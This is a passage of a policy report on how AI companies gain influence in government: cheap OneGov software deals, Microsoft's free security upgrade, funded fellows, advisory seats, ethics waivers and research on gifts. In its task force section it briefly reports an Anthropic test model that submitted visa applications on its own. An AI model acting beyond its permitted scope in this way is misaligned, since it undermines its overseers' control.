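| Amazon | Up to $1 billion in cloud credits | Civilian agencies | Original offer runs to December 2028 |

Perplexity charged 25 cents per agency, and an agency could order ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for $3.14 in total. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025). The offer was only for users who already had G5, Microsoft's most expensive government licence.

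GSA has described the OpenAI price inconsistently. Its announcement set the price at $1 per agency, but its website later listed $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 users would pay $1 under the first description and $10,000 under the second, both a tiny fraction of the normal price.

GSA (2025) described Anthropic's offer as covering all three branches of government. OpenAI's 2026 agreement also covers Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments. AI firms are therefore supplying cheap tools to the people who write AI laws and hear lawsuits about AI. A judge who drafts with Claude gains nothing personally from ruling for Anthropic, so favours are a smaller concern than the risk that institutions will come to depend on a company whose conduct they have to judge.

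Amazon's credits work differently from the one-dollar offers. They cover work such as moving an agency's systems to Amazon's cloud, upgrading them and training staff. An agency benefits only if it uses Amazon's services, and it keeps paying for them after the credits run out. Public Citizen lists the $1 billion in credits among Amazon's favours to the administration but leaves it out of its $653 million total. That was the right choice, because $1 billion is the maximum discount and would have exceeded everything else in the total combined.

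### What happened at renewal

OpenAI's replacement deal began on 1 October 2026 and lasts 27 months. Agencies now pay half the usual rate per token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and GSA says there is no minimum order. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user and said the deal would open access to about 23 million people across all levels of government.

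Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then also moved to charging for usage, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google instead extended its 47-cent deal for a second time in November, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, although its reseller's website had warned that customers would have to renew at a price per user. Google may have needed more time to agree new terms. An agency unhappy with its ChatGPT bill can switch to Gemini for 47 cents until at least the end of February.

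### An agency with 10,000 users

Before the promotion, agencies paid $191 per user a year for ChatGPT Enterprise, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Businesses typically paid around $60 a month, or $720 a year, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1*. The government was already paying about a quarter of the commercial price.

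The last two rows below use invented levels of usage, because the bill now depends on how much staff use the product.

| Price for 10,000 users | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial price | 10,000 × $60 × 12 | $7.2 million |
| Earlier government price | 10,000 × $191 | $1.91 million |
| Promotional price | $1 for the whole agency | $1 |
| After the promotion, light use | $10 of tokens per user a month, at half price | $600,000 |
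| After the promotion, heavy use | $50 of tokens per user a month, at half price | $3 million |

The implied discount during the promotion was $1,909,999 from the earlier government price. After the promotion ends, the agency pays more than it did under the old licences if its average user uses more than about $32 of tokens a month at full rates. Below that, it pays less, and it also avoids $1.8 million a year in waived licence fees.

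The bill is hard to predict, though. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that sellers are not open about how they count and charge for tokens. A few heavy users can also account for most of the cost. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 users each consume $200 of tokens a month and the rest $5. The agency would pay about $2.9 million a year, more than four-fifths of it for those 1,000 users. GSA tells agencies that "usage costs can grow quickly without proper monitoring and management controls", as ProPublica noted in an article on lessons from earlier technology deals.

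The discount also overstates the size of the gift. An agency that would have bought only 2,000 licences at $191 each saved $382,000 on those, and the other 8,000 were worth less to it than $191 each. GSA's savings figures probably have the same problem. GSA credits the AI agreements with saving $1.4 billion while giving about 3.5 million employees access to AI tools. That is $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence. Many employees may have access to several tools, but agencies probably would not have spent that much without the discounts.

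### What the suppliers gain

The most obvious gain for AI firms is that government staff get into the habit of using their products. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, but that staff come to rely on it anyway. "Most people just stay with whatever it is", she said at a webinar described in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), because moving is such a nuisance. An agency that switches has to rebuild projects, retrain staff and connect the new product to its records. If it withdraws the tools altogether, some staff may turn to unapproved ones.

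Suppliers also learn how each agency uses their products. OpenAI said it would not train its models on federal data, but usage records are still useful to suppliers when negotiating prices. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected suppliers to base renewal prices on usage and welcomed this as more transparent. Suppliers can also tell from the records which agencies would find it hardest to stop using their products.

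Having federal customers helps AI firms sell to other customers. A city council worried about security, for example, may be reassured that federal departments use the same product. By August 2026 OpenAI had more than a million users in federal, state and local government.

The deals also produce political goodwill. They let the administration announce large savings, and both GSA and Sam Altman tied OpenAI's offer to Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 in August 2025, but this did not stop the Pentagon from declaring the company a supply chain risk the following year. GSA's list of agreements in the spring of 2026 did not include Claude. By October GSA had signed a new agreement with Anthropic, although the company's legal fight with the Pentagon continued.

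### Microsoft's free security upgrade

The best evidence that free software can lead to lasting sales comes from an offer by Microsoft. In 2021, after Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal federal data, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's defences. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies its G5 security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

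ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. They said the company had tried for years to sell agencies the G5 licence, which costs nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many of them had. Officials had refused because they already had similar tools from other suppliers. An earlier free trial of a single security tool had attracted less interest than Microsoft wanted, so this time the consultants were to make sure agencies actually used the product.

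A Microsoft vice president asked staff to forecast which customers would be paying for G5 once the free period ended. "It was explicit that this was the end game", said a former sales leader who had worked inside the Defense Department. The department began paying, as did many civilian agencies. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, and the upgrades brought more business to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

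Microsoft says its only aim was to answer an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. The White House had asked for help, and the agencies needed better security. Some might have bought G5 after the attack even without a free trial. Still, the former employees describe a plan to create dependence, and their account fits what happened next. The company's 2025 agreement with GSA follows the same approach, with 70% off for agencies that move from G3 to G5 and free Copilot for those that already have G5.

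A chatbot is easier to replace than a security system built into every computer in a department. Microsoft also faced little competition in 2021, whereas at least six companies offered agencies AI tools for a dollar or less in the OneGov deals. The Microsoft case is therefore a better guide to what suppliers hope for than to how often they will succeed. The case becomes more relevant as agencies move from chatbots to AI agents connected to their own systems, because those agents take more work to replace.

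### The case for the deals

Agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same software. GSA argues that buying as one customer gives the government more bargaining power. Laura Stanton, who ran GSA's purchasing arm when the OpenAI renewal was announced, said agencies had wanted to try the new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". A year at a low price lets them find out whether staff use a product before they spend millions on it.

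The strongest argument for the deals is competition. An agency that tries three chatbots at once learns which it prefers and can credibly threaten to leave any of them. This seems to have worked so far. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering large discounts with no minimum purchase, and Google was still charging 47 cents.

Tillipman is less optimistic. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", she wrote in a March 2026 paper, urging agencies to secure future prices and exit terms while they could still walk away. A 50% discount also protects an agency only as long as the full price does not rise. Counting how many agencies changed or dropped a supplier when the promotion ended would settle the disagreement, but GSA's renewal announcement does not include that number.

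A trade group whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft asked the administration to publish when each OneGov discount expires and how much prices are likely to rise, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). The group's members could publish their own renewal prices without waiting for the administration.

### Why charging a dollar matters

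Federal procurement law generally bars gifts from contractors and requires open competition for government business. An agency may accept free services if the donor agrees in writing not to be paid for them. Microsoft said it had such agreements for its consultants in 2021. Eve Lyon, a former federal procurement attorney, told ProPublica that the agreements might have helped the company pass the "laugh test", but that being technically legal did not make the arrangement right.

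Charging $1 makes the gift a purchase, so the agency needs no gift agreement and has no reason to ask what the giver wants from government. The low price also lets the agency avoid comparing suppliers. GSA says that agencies must follow the normal ordering procedures for OneGov deals, but those procedures require no comparison for very small orders, which meant orders up to $10,000 when the deals began. A $1.91 million order for the same software would have required one.

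Ask Sage, a small Virginia competitor that sells AI tools to government, unsuccessfully challenged the OpenAI deal at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. The company argued that a $1 unlimited licence was inconsistent with commercial practice and risked locking agencies into OpenAI's products.

GAO dismissed the complaint in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) without deciding whether its claims were true. ChatGPT had been on the price list of a reseller, Carahsoft, since June 2024, and GSA had only changed the price. GAO treats such changes as part of managing an existing contract, which it does not review. It makes an exception when a change exceeds the scope of the original contract, but only for companies that could have bid for that contract. Ask Sage did not qualify because it sold through Carahsoft. The companies most likely to be hurt by a one-dollar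 price may therefore be unable to challenge it at GAO if they sell through the same reseller.

Another rule addresses "buying-in", which SamSearch's *FAR 3.501-2* summarises as offering an artificially low price to win a contract and recovering the loss later. Officials must try to prevent that recovery, but the duty applies to later contracts that the government prices by examining the seller's costs. The government usually buys commercial software at market prices, so the rule probably offers little protection here. Agreeing the second year's price before the first year begins would protect the government better.

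### Vendor staff and training

Microsoft's consultants worked inside agencies. Under one proposal, they would have government desks, phones and access to federal networks, and would train employees as well as install the software. xAI's OneGov offer likewise includes engineers who help agencies adopt Grok, and OpenAI's includes introductory courses and guided learning. The company that made a tool is well placed to teach staff how to use it, but its employees are unlikely to recommend a rival's product or suggest that an agency doesn't need one.

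Governments outside the United States accept similar help. In July 2025 Britain announced a fellowship that places AI engineers in government for a year. Meta funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The fellows build open-source tools, and Meta was then the best-known American publisher of openly available models. The same month, Google agreed to help train up to 100,000 British public servants in digital skills.

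### Fellows in Congress

Congressional offices have few technical specialists and welcome fellows whose salaries someone else pays. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. Two months earlier, it had reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

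In both programmes the organisation selects the fellows, and offices then interview them and decide whether to take them. The funders do not place fellows with particular senators. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and does not advocate particular policies. Critics in 2023 worried less that individual fellows would receive instructions than about the concerns fellows would bring with them. In Horizon's case, critics feared that Congress would focus on catastrophic risks at the expense of present harms.

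A funder of fellowships can influence policy by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for. This does not necessarily help AI companies, because people worried about catastrophic risk often favour rules that developers oppose. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the fellowships served the company. A fellow who works on AI bills with money from five large AI firms has a more direct conflict of interest, although the firms share the cost through a scientific society, which makes it harder for any one of them to claim the fellow's loyalty.

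Congress has some safeguards. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit the organisation sponsoring them. In the Senate, fellows who work full time for more than 90 days must agree to follow the staff code of conduct, and supervisors must report outside pay. These rules work best when an employer lends its own worker. When companies fund a nonprofit that pays the fellow, the nonprofit is the formal sponsor, so an office could follow the House guidance without asking which companies fund the nonprofit.

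## Seats on government advisory bodies

An advisory seat is membership of a body that advises the government but cannot make decisions for it. Unlike fellows in Congress, who work for the senator or representative who takes them on, executives with an advisory seat keep running their companies while they help write advice to the government. In March 2026 Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and eleven others to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

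Members of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology serve without pay, so a company in effect donates its executive's time. But the government chooses whom to invite, and many companies would like an invitation, so a seat can be just as much a favour to the company.

### What a firm gets from a seat

The order that created the council requires agencies to give it scientific and technical information when its co-chairs ask and the law allows (Federal Register, 2025). The co-chairs can also request security clearances for members. A member may therefore learn about an agency's plans or concerns before competitors do.

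Members also help frame the questions an advisory body studies. A report on how AI can speed up drug discovery leads to different policies from a report on how AI might help someone make a pathogen, even if both are accurate. A company without a seat can send written comments, as many did for the AI Action Plan, but usually after officials have chosen the topic.

Advising the president also raises an executive's standing, which may make it easier to reassure customers and foreign governments, and the executive sees senior officials without having to ask for a meeting.

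### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies or the president. Their membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. Committees must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public unless a specific exception applies, keep minutes and let people inspect their records. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) show a typical case from April 2024, when an earlier version of the council discussed its report on AI in research in a livestreamed meeting before voting on it.

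The balance rule is hard to enforce because the act does not define a fair balance, and judges disagree about whether they can apply the rule. In 2020 a federal judge applied it, ruling against a policing commission whose members all came from law enforcement.

The government can also get advice from companies without triggering the act's main requirements:

- A subcommittee that reports to its parent committee can usually meet in private. PCAST may create such groups. The parent must then discuss their work in public and not simply approve it.
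- Officials can ask a roomful of companies for their individual views instead of a joint recommendation. In December 2025 representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met the energy secretary and White House officials about using AI in federal science, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*.
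- A group made up only of federal officials is exempt. In 2005 an appeals court held that Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force stayed exempt even if industry representatives attended its meetings, as long as they had no vote or veto.
- The secretary of homeland security can exempt that department's advisory bodies.

Each exemption has a sensible use. Officials would struggle to do their work if every conversation with several companies required public notice. But together the exemptions let the government choose how much the public sees, and it has the most reason to keep advice private when that advice would be embarrassing.

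### How conflict waivers work

Criminal law bars federal officials from taking part in government matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. The ban also covers special government employees, who are part-time or temporary officials subject to lighter ethics rules than regular staff. It does not cover committee members who represent an industry, because the government expects them to argue for that industry.

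The official who made the appointment can waive the ban after finding that the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the person's work. For special government employees on committees under the 1972 act, the official only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the conflict. A separate regulation lets these committee members advise on industry-wide matters that affect their employer, but it does not cover shares they own. An executive with a large shareholding, such as Huang, would normally need a waiver for those shares.

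David Sacks is the best-known recipient of such waivers in AI policy. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and became, as a special government employee, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. By March he and the firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own, according to a government ethics memo described by Fortune (2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI.

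He kept many of his investments. Public Citizen cites a New York Times count of at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The count shows how widely his interests were spread but not how much they were worth, because a small stake in a company that merely uses AI counts the same as a large stake in an AI developer.

Sacks's crypto waiver of 5 March 2025 covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, this phrase means policies that affect a whole industry, such as a regulation, rather than a contract or case involving one company. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites the stricter of the two waiver tests as its legal basis, so the White House had to find that his remaining interests were unlikely to affect his work.

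Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver. The firing makes the approval less reassuring, but it is not evidence that anyone pressured the office's staff.

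In December 2025 Sacks helped shape Trump's executive order against state AI laws. According to Michigan Public, the idea had been shelved the first few times he argued for it. His persistence probably mattered, but his investments may not have been the reason he persisted, since he has long favoured light regulation. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also lobbying for the order.

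Special government employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365. They face lighter rules because the job is temporary (Senator Warren's office, 2025). In September 2025, lawmakers asked David Sacks, the AI and crypto czar, whether he had exceeded the limit. About 170 weekdays had passed since the inauguration, so he would have complied only if he had taken at least 40 of them off. He left the post in March 2026 after reaching the limit, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

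David Sacks remained influential after a 130-day limit, meant to keep his role temporary, ended his official post. He stayed on as co-chair of PCAST, where he said he could make recommendations on "an expanded range of technology topics" (DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*). A Trump adviser said that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar" (Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), and six months later the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

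### The main American bodies

| Body | People from AI firms | Powers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board (2024) | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, among 22 members | Advised the homeland security secretary | Voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure |
| Army Reserve Detachment 201 (2025) | Executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and a former OpenAI executive | Advise the Army as part-time officers | Internal advice |
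| PCAST (as filled in 2026) | Six of the first 13 appointees | Advises the president | Report on AI risk, commissioned in October 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | None among its leaders, who are officials; they meet the firms | Advises on federal AI policy and oversees a voluntary accord | Deadlines for the accord's commitments |

The AI Safety and Security Board came closest to the balance that the 1972 act describes. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary under Biden, also appointed civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. He left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for using AI in systems such as power grids. Its recommendations for developers included testing models for dangerous capabilities and supporting independent assessments of the riskiest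 ones. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a unit meant to help it adopt new technology: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. About seven weeks later it signed the $10 billion agreement with Palantir. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, which must have taken much longer than seven weeks to arrange, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. A more realistic concern is that an officer learns what the Army will want to buy in a few years. The officers' advice also leaves no published report that outsiders could compare with later purchases.

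### The president's council

Six of PCAST's first 13 appointees came from AI firms: Zuckerberg, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Lisa Su of AMD. The others included Michael Dell, whose company sells servers for AI, and Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm lobbied against state AI laws. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) called the members the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology".

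Only one of the announced PCAST members, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Only two of the seven industry members then were chief executives, and the rest ran research or technology departments. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, up to a limit of 24, so the balance could still improve.

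The switch to chief executives weakens the argument that the government wants expertise. Huang and Su are engineers and know a great deal about chips, but a head of research usually knows more about how a model behaves and has less responsibility for the share price. A chief executive's advantage is the power to commit the company, which is useful in a negotiation but not in writing a scientific report.

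Gifts do not predict these seats well. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all donated to the White House ballroom and got no seats, while Oracle, which was not among the largest technology donors, got two.

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang would therefore help assess how well companies such as their own control their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google and Meta, had no one among PCAST's first 13 members. Even if every member writes in good faith, the report could give members' companies a commercial advantage if it finds the greatest danger in the kind of model a rival sells.

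### Firms and the White House AI task force

According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs are also officials. It has 120 days from its first meeting on 15 October, or until about 12 February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI.

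The companies have no formal seat, but that summer they had already gained privileged access to the government's plan for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies went to Washington to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the plan. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still secret in September, although officials had finalised it in August.

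It is less clear how much the companies could change the text. Fortune described it as the current draft, while Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* called it the completed version. If the text was complete, the meeting gave the companies early information but little influence over its contents.

By December, six signatories of a voluntary White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) were settling the timetable for their own obligations. They met the task force and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs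 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Under the 2005 ruling on Cheney's task force, meetings like this probably fall outside the advisory committee law, because the companies have no vote on what the task force recommends.

The task force has not always been friendly to the companies. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In response, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is building a system for companies to report such incidents. Still, no new laws or rules were discussed at the October meeting.

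### Britain and the European Union

British governments also give company executives advisory roles, and no general law requires advisory bodies to meet in public. In 2024 the government chose Clare Barclay, a senior Microsoft executive, to chair the council that advises it on industrial strategy. It also asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 it committed to taking forward all 50 of his recommendations. That figure overstates his influence, because ministers had commissioned the plan and Clifford worked with their officials while writing it.

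The European Commission's expert group on AI, appointed in 2018, had 52 members, including employees of Google, IBM and SAP. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in 2019 that industry influence had led the group to drop "red lines" from its ethics guidelines. He had helped draft these red lines, which were uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Two months later the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, banned social scoring. Industry members may have softened the guidelines, but they did not prevent the ban, which had little effect on their business because few of their companies sold such systems.

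The AI Act now separates interested parties from independent experts. It creates an advisory forum in which companies sit alongside civil society groups and academics, and a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers.

### Do members' ties change their advice?

The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and records each member's vote. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), by the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter, compared the votes of nearly 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011 with their disclosed financial interests.

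| Panel member | Chance of voting for the company's drug |
|---|---|
| Typical member | about 52% |
| Member with financial ties only to that company | about 63% |
| Member who sat on an advisory board for that company alone | about 84% |

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed little of this bias. One explanation is that approving a drug often hurts rival manufacturers, so a member paid by several competing companies has reasons both to favor and to oppose approval.

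This reassuring result may not apply to AI policy. Meta, Google and OpenAI compete for customers, but all three wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. For an adviser invested in all three, every stake would be a reason to support the override. Sacks's hundreds of stakes therefore don't protect against a conflict of interest on issues where the industry agrees.

Some of the difference Pham-Kanter found is probably a selection effect, because companies may hire experts who already think well of their drugs. The 84% figure is less certain than the others because few members had exclusive advisory-board ties. One conflicted member also rarely decides the result. On a panel of 12, replacing a typical member with one tied only to the company adds about 0.11 expected votes in the company's favour, or 0.32 if the tie is an advisory-board seat.

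Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) reached a similar conclusion from 221 FDA panel meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs under review, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. The FDA can also ignore its panels. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the agency departed from 22% of panel recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually by taking a stricter position.

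The conflicts on PCAST are much larger than those in these studies. The FDA's panel members were mostly doctors and academics with outside income, and the company whose drug was under review had no vote. Conflicted members were also usually a minority, whereas people from AI firms held nearly half of PCAST's first 13 seats.

Research on other federal committees mostly concerns who sits on them and how well agencies screen members for conflicts of interest, because few committees record individual votes. A Washington Post analysis in 2014 found that 85% of the 566 members of US trade advisory committees came from companies or trade groups. In 2009, the health department's inspector general reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the special government employees on its committees. Neither finding shows that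 industry representation or failed conflict checks changed a policy.

### Expertise, and one recommendation traced

The main argument for giving companies seats is that they know things the government doesn't. Only the developers have full access to their most advanced models, and Anthropic's staff were best placed to explain why a test model had applied for visas. But the government can get this information without letting companies help write the recommendations. At FDA panels, the manufacturer presents its evidence and answers questions, and then the experts vote without the manufacturer.

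One recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence became policy, so the commission can be used to test what advisory seats achieve. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it. Its 15 members included Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior employees of Microsoft and Google.

In March 2020 the commission recommended a task force and a pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and data. The commission was still meeting in private at the time, and three months later a judge ruled that it had to follow the advisory committee law. Congress ordered the task force in a defence bill that became law in January 2021. In 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, and in January 2024 the National Science Foundation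 began a much smaller pilot.

Four of the companies represented on the commission, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, sold cloud computing and stood to gain from a large public programme that would need it. But Stanford University had already been campaigning for a national research cloud, and other universities supported the idea. The pilot also relied partly on donations, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in support from Nvidia, which had no seat on the commission. The commission probably helped the proposal reach Congress quickly, but given the universities' support, some version would likely have got there even if the four companies had not been members.

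## How gifts have affected lawmaking in other industries

The studies of drug panels could not fully separate influence from a selection effect. Researchers have handled this problem better in other studies, by running experiments or by following the same company, official or doctor over time. Most of this work concerns laboratory games, medicine, corporate charity and campaign money, and little of it concerns gifts to public institutions.

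### A small gift in the laboratory

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, had students in Munich play a game in which a decision-maker buys one of two products for a client. She earns 20 tokens whichever she chooses. Each product comes from a different producer, who earns 16 tokens if she picks it and nothing otherwise. The products are lotteries that pay the client one of two amounts with equal probability. Before the producers know what the products are, one producer gets a spare token, which he can keep or turn into a two-token gift to the decision-maker.

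These rules remove the ordinary reasons for returning a favour. The gift contains no information about the product, the players get new partners each round, and the producer never learns which product the decision-maker bought. When the game was played without gifts, decision-makers chose what the clients wanted 92% of the time.

Decision-makers picked the potential giver's product in 34% of rounds when gifts were impossible, 68% when he gave them the token and 21% when he kept it. In some rounds, his product was worth six tokens less on average than the alternative, and no sensible buyer would have preferred it, whatever their attitude to risk. Almost half of the decision-makers who had received a gift still bought it, giving up six tokens of the client's money after receiving two themselves, compared with fewer than one in ten when gifts were impossible. Giving away one token instead of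 keeping it raised the producer's chance of a sale by 47 percentage points, which was worth about 7.5 tokens to him.

Recipients knew that the giver wanted to influence them, but they returned the favour anyway. The effect was smaller when decision-makers bought for themselves rather than at a client's expense, and it vanished for the worst products. Telling the client about the gift and the purchase made almost no difference. Tripling the gift weakened its effect, possibly because recipients expected a producer to pass on something so valuable and felt less grateful when he did. *You owe me* (2017), the version of the research published by the American Economic Association, involved 740 students and found that recipients of the larger gift were 22% less likely to favour the giver.

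Decision-makers were less likely to buy from a producer who had kept the token, even when his product was better. When it was worth two tokens more than the rival's, 92% bought it in the game without gifts, but only 56% did so after he had kept the token. A firm that gives to avoid punishment similarly fears that it will lose a decision it deserves to win if it declines a request for money.

The effects may be weaker in politics than in the experiment for two reasons. First, rival companies often give to the same politician, whereas only one producer could give in each round of the experiment, because Malmendier and Schmidt thought that gifts from both might cancel out. Second, the students were playing for only about €12.50 each, and no voters, lawyers or colleagues checked their choices. However, unlike the students, politicians deal with the same companies for years and can hope for further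 gifts, which gives them a reason to return favours.

### Meals for doctors

Researchers have also looked for this effect outside the laboratory, in medicine. The US government publishes records of drug companies' payments to doctors and of what doctors prescribe under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, matched the two sets of records for 279,669 doctors. They studied one heavily promoted brand-name drug in each of four drug classes. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

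| Promoted drug | Type | Share of prescriptions in its class | Odds of prescribing it, doctors with one meal compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 times |
| Nebivolol | Blood pressure (beta blocker) | 3.3% | 1.70 times |
| Olmesartan | Blood pressure (ACE inhibitor or ARB) | 1.6% | 1.52 times |
| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressant | 0.6% | 2.18 times |

The largest odds ratio, 2.18, was for the drug that doctors prescribed least. That ratio corresponds to a share of about 1.3% of prescriptions instead of 0.6%, or seven more in every thousand. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates.

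These results show "an association, not a cause-and-effect relationship", as DeJong and colleagues write. Sales representatives choose which doctors to invite, and doctors choose which invitations to accept, so a doctor who already favours a drug is more likely to end up at a meal about it. The payment records also ran only from August to December 2013, while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before the meal. Fortune's *A Cheap Lunch From a Pharma Rep Can Influence Doctors’ Prescriptions* (2016) reported that the drug industry's trade group disputed the suggestion that companies were manipulating doctors. RheumNow's *A $20 Drug Company Meal Yields 2-5 Times More Prescriptions* notes that defenders of the meals also argue that they help doctors discuss new treatments.

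Later research makes it more likely that payments influence prescribing, though the effect appears smaller. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) found that doctors prescribed 4% more of a company's cancer drug in the year after receiving a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year, a pattern that a doctor's long-standing preference for the drug would not produce. Spending on cancer drugs rose, but patients did not live longer, which counts against the idea that the companies were mainly passing on useful information.

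In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025) studied how drug companies' payments to doctors affected prescriptions of heart drugs. They used differences in payments that arose because teaching hospitals' conflict-of-interest rules also affected doctors elsewhere, so the result depends less on whom the companies chose to pay. They found that payments influenced some doctors' prescribing more than others', and that companies targeted the doctors who responded most. If companies choose politicians in the same way, the average effect of gifts across all politicians will understate their effect on the politicians companies target.

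### Corporate charity and congressional committees

Unlike a doctor, who decides alone what to prescribe, a member of Congress has one vote among hundreds. Ethics rules usually prevent a company from buying a member lunch, but it can support a charity the member cares about. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in Congressman Joe Baca's California district. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees.

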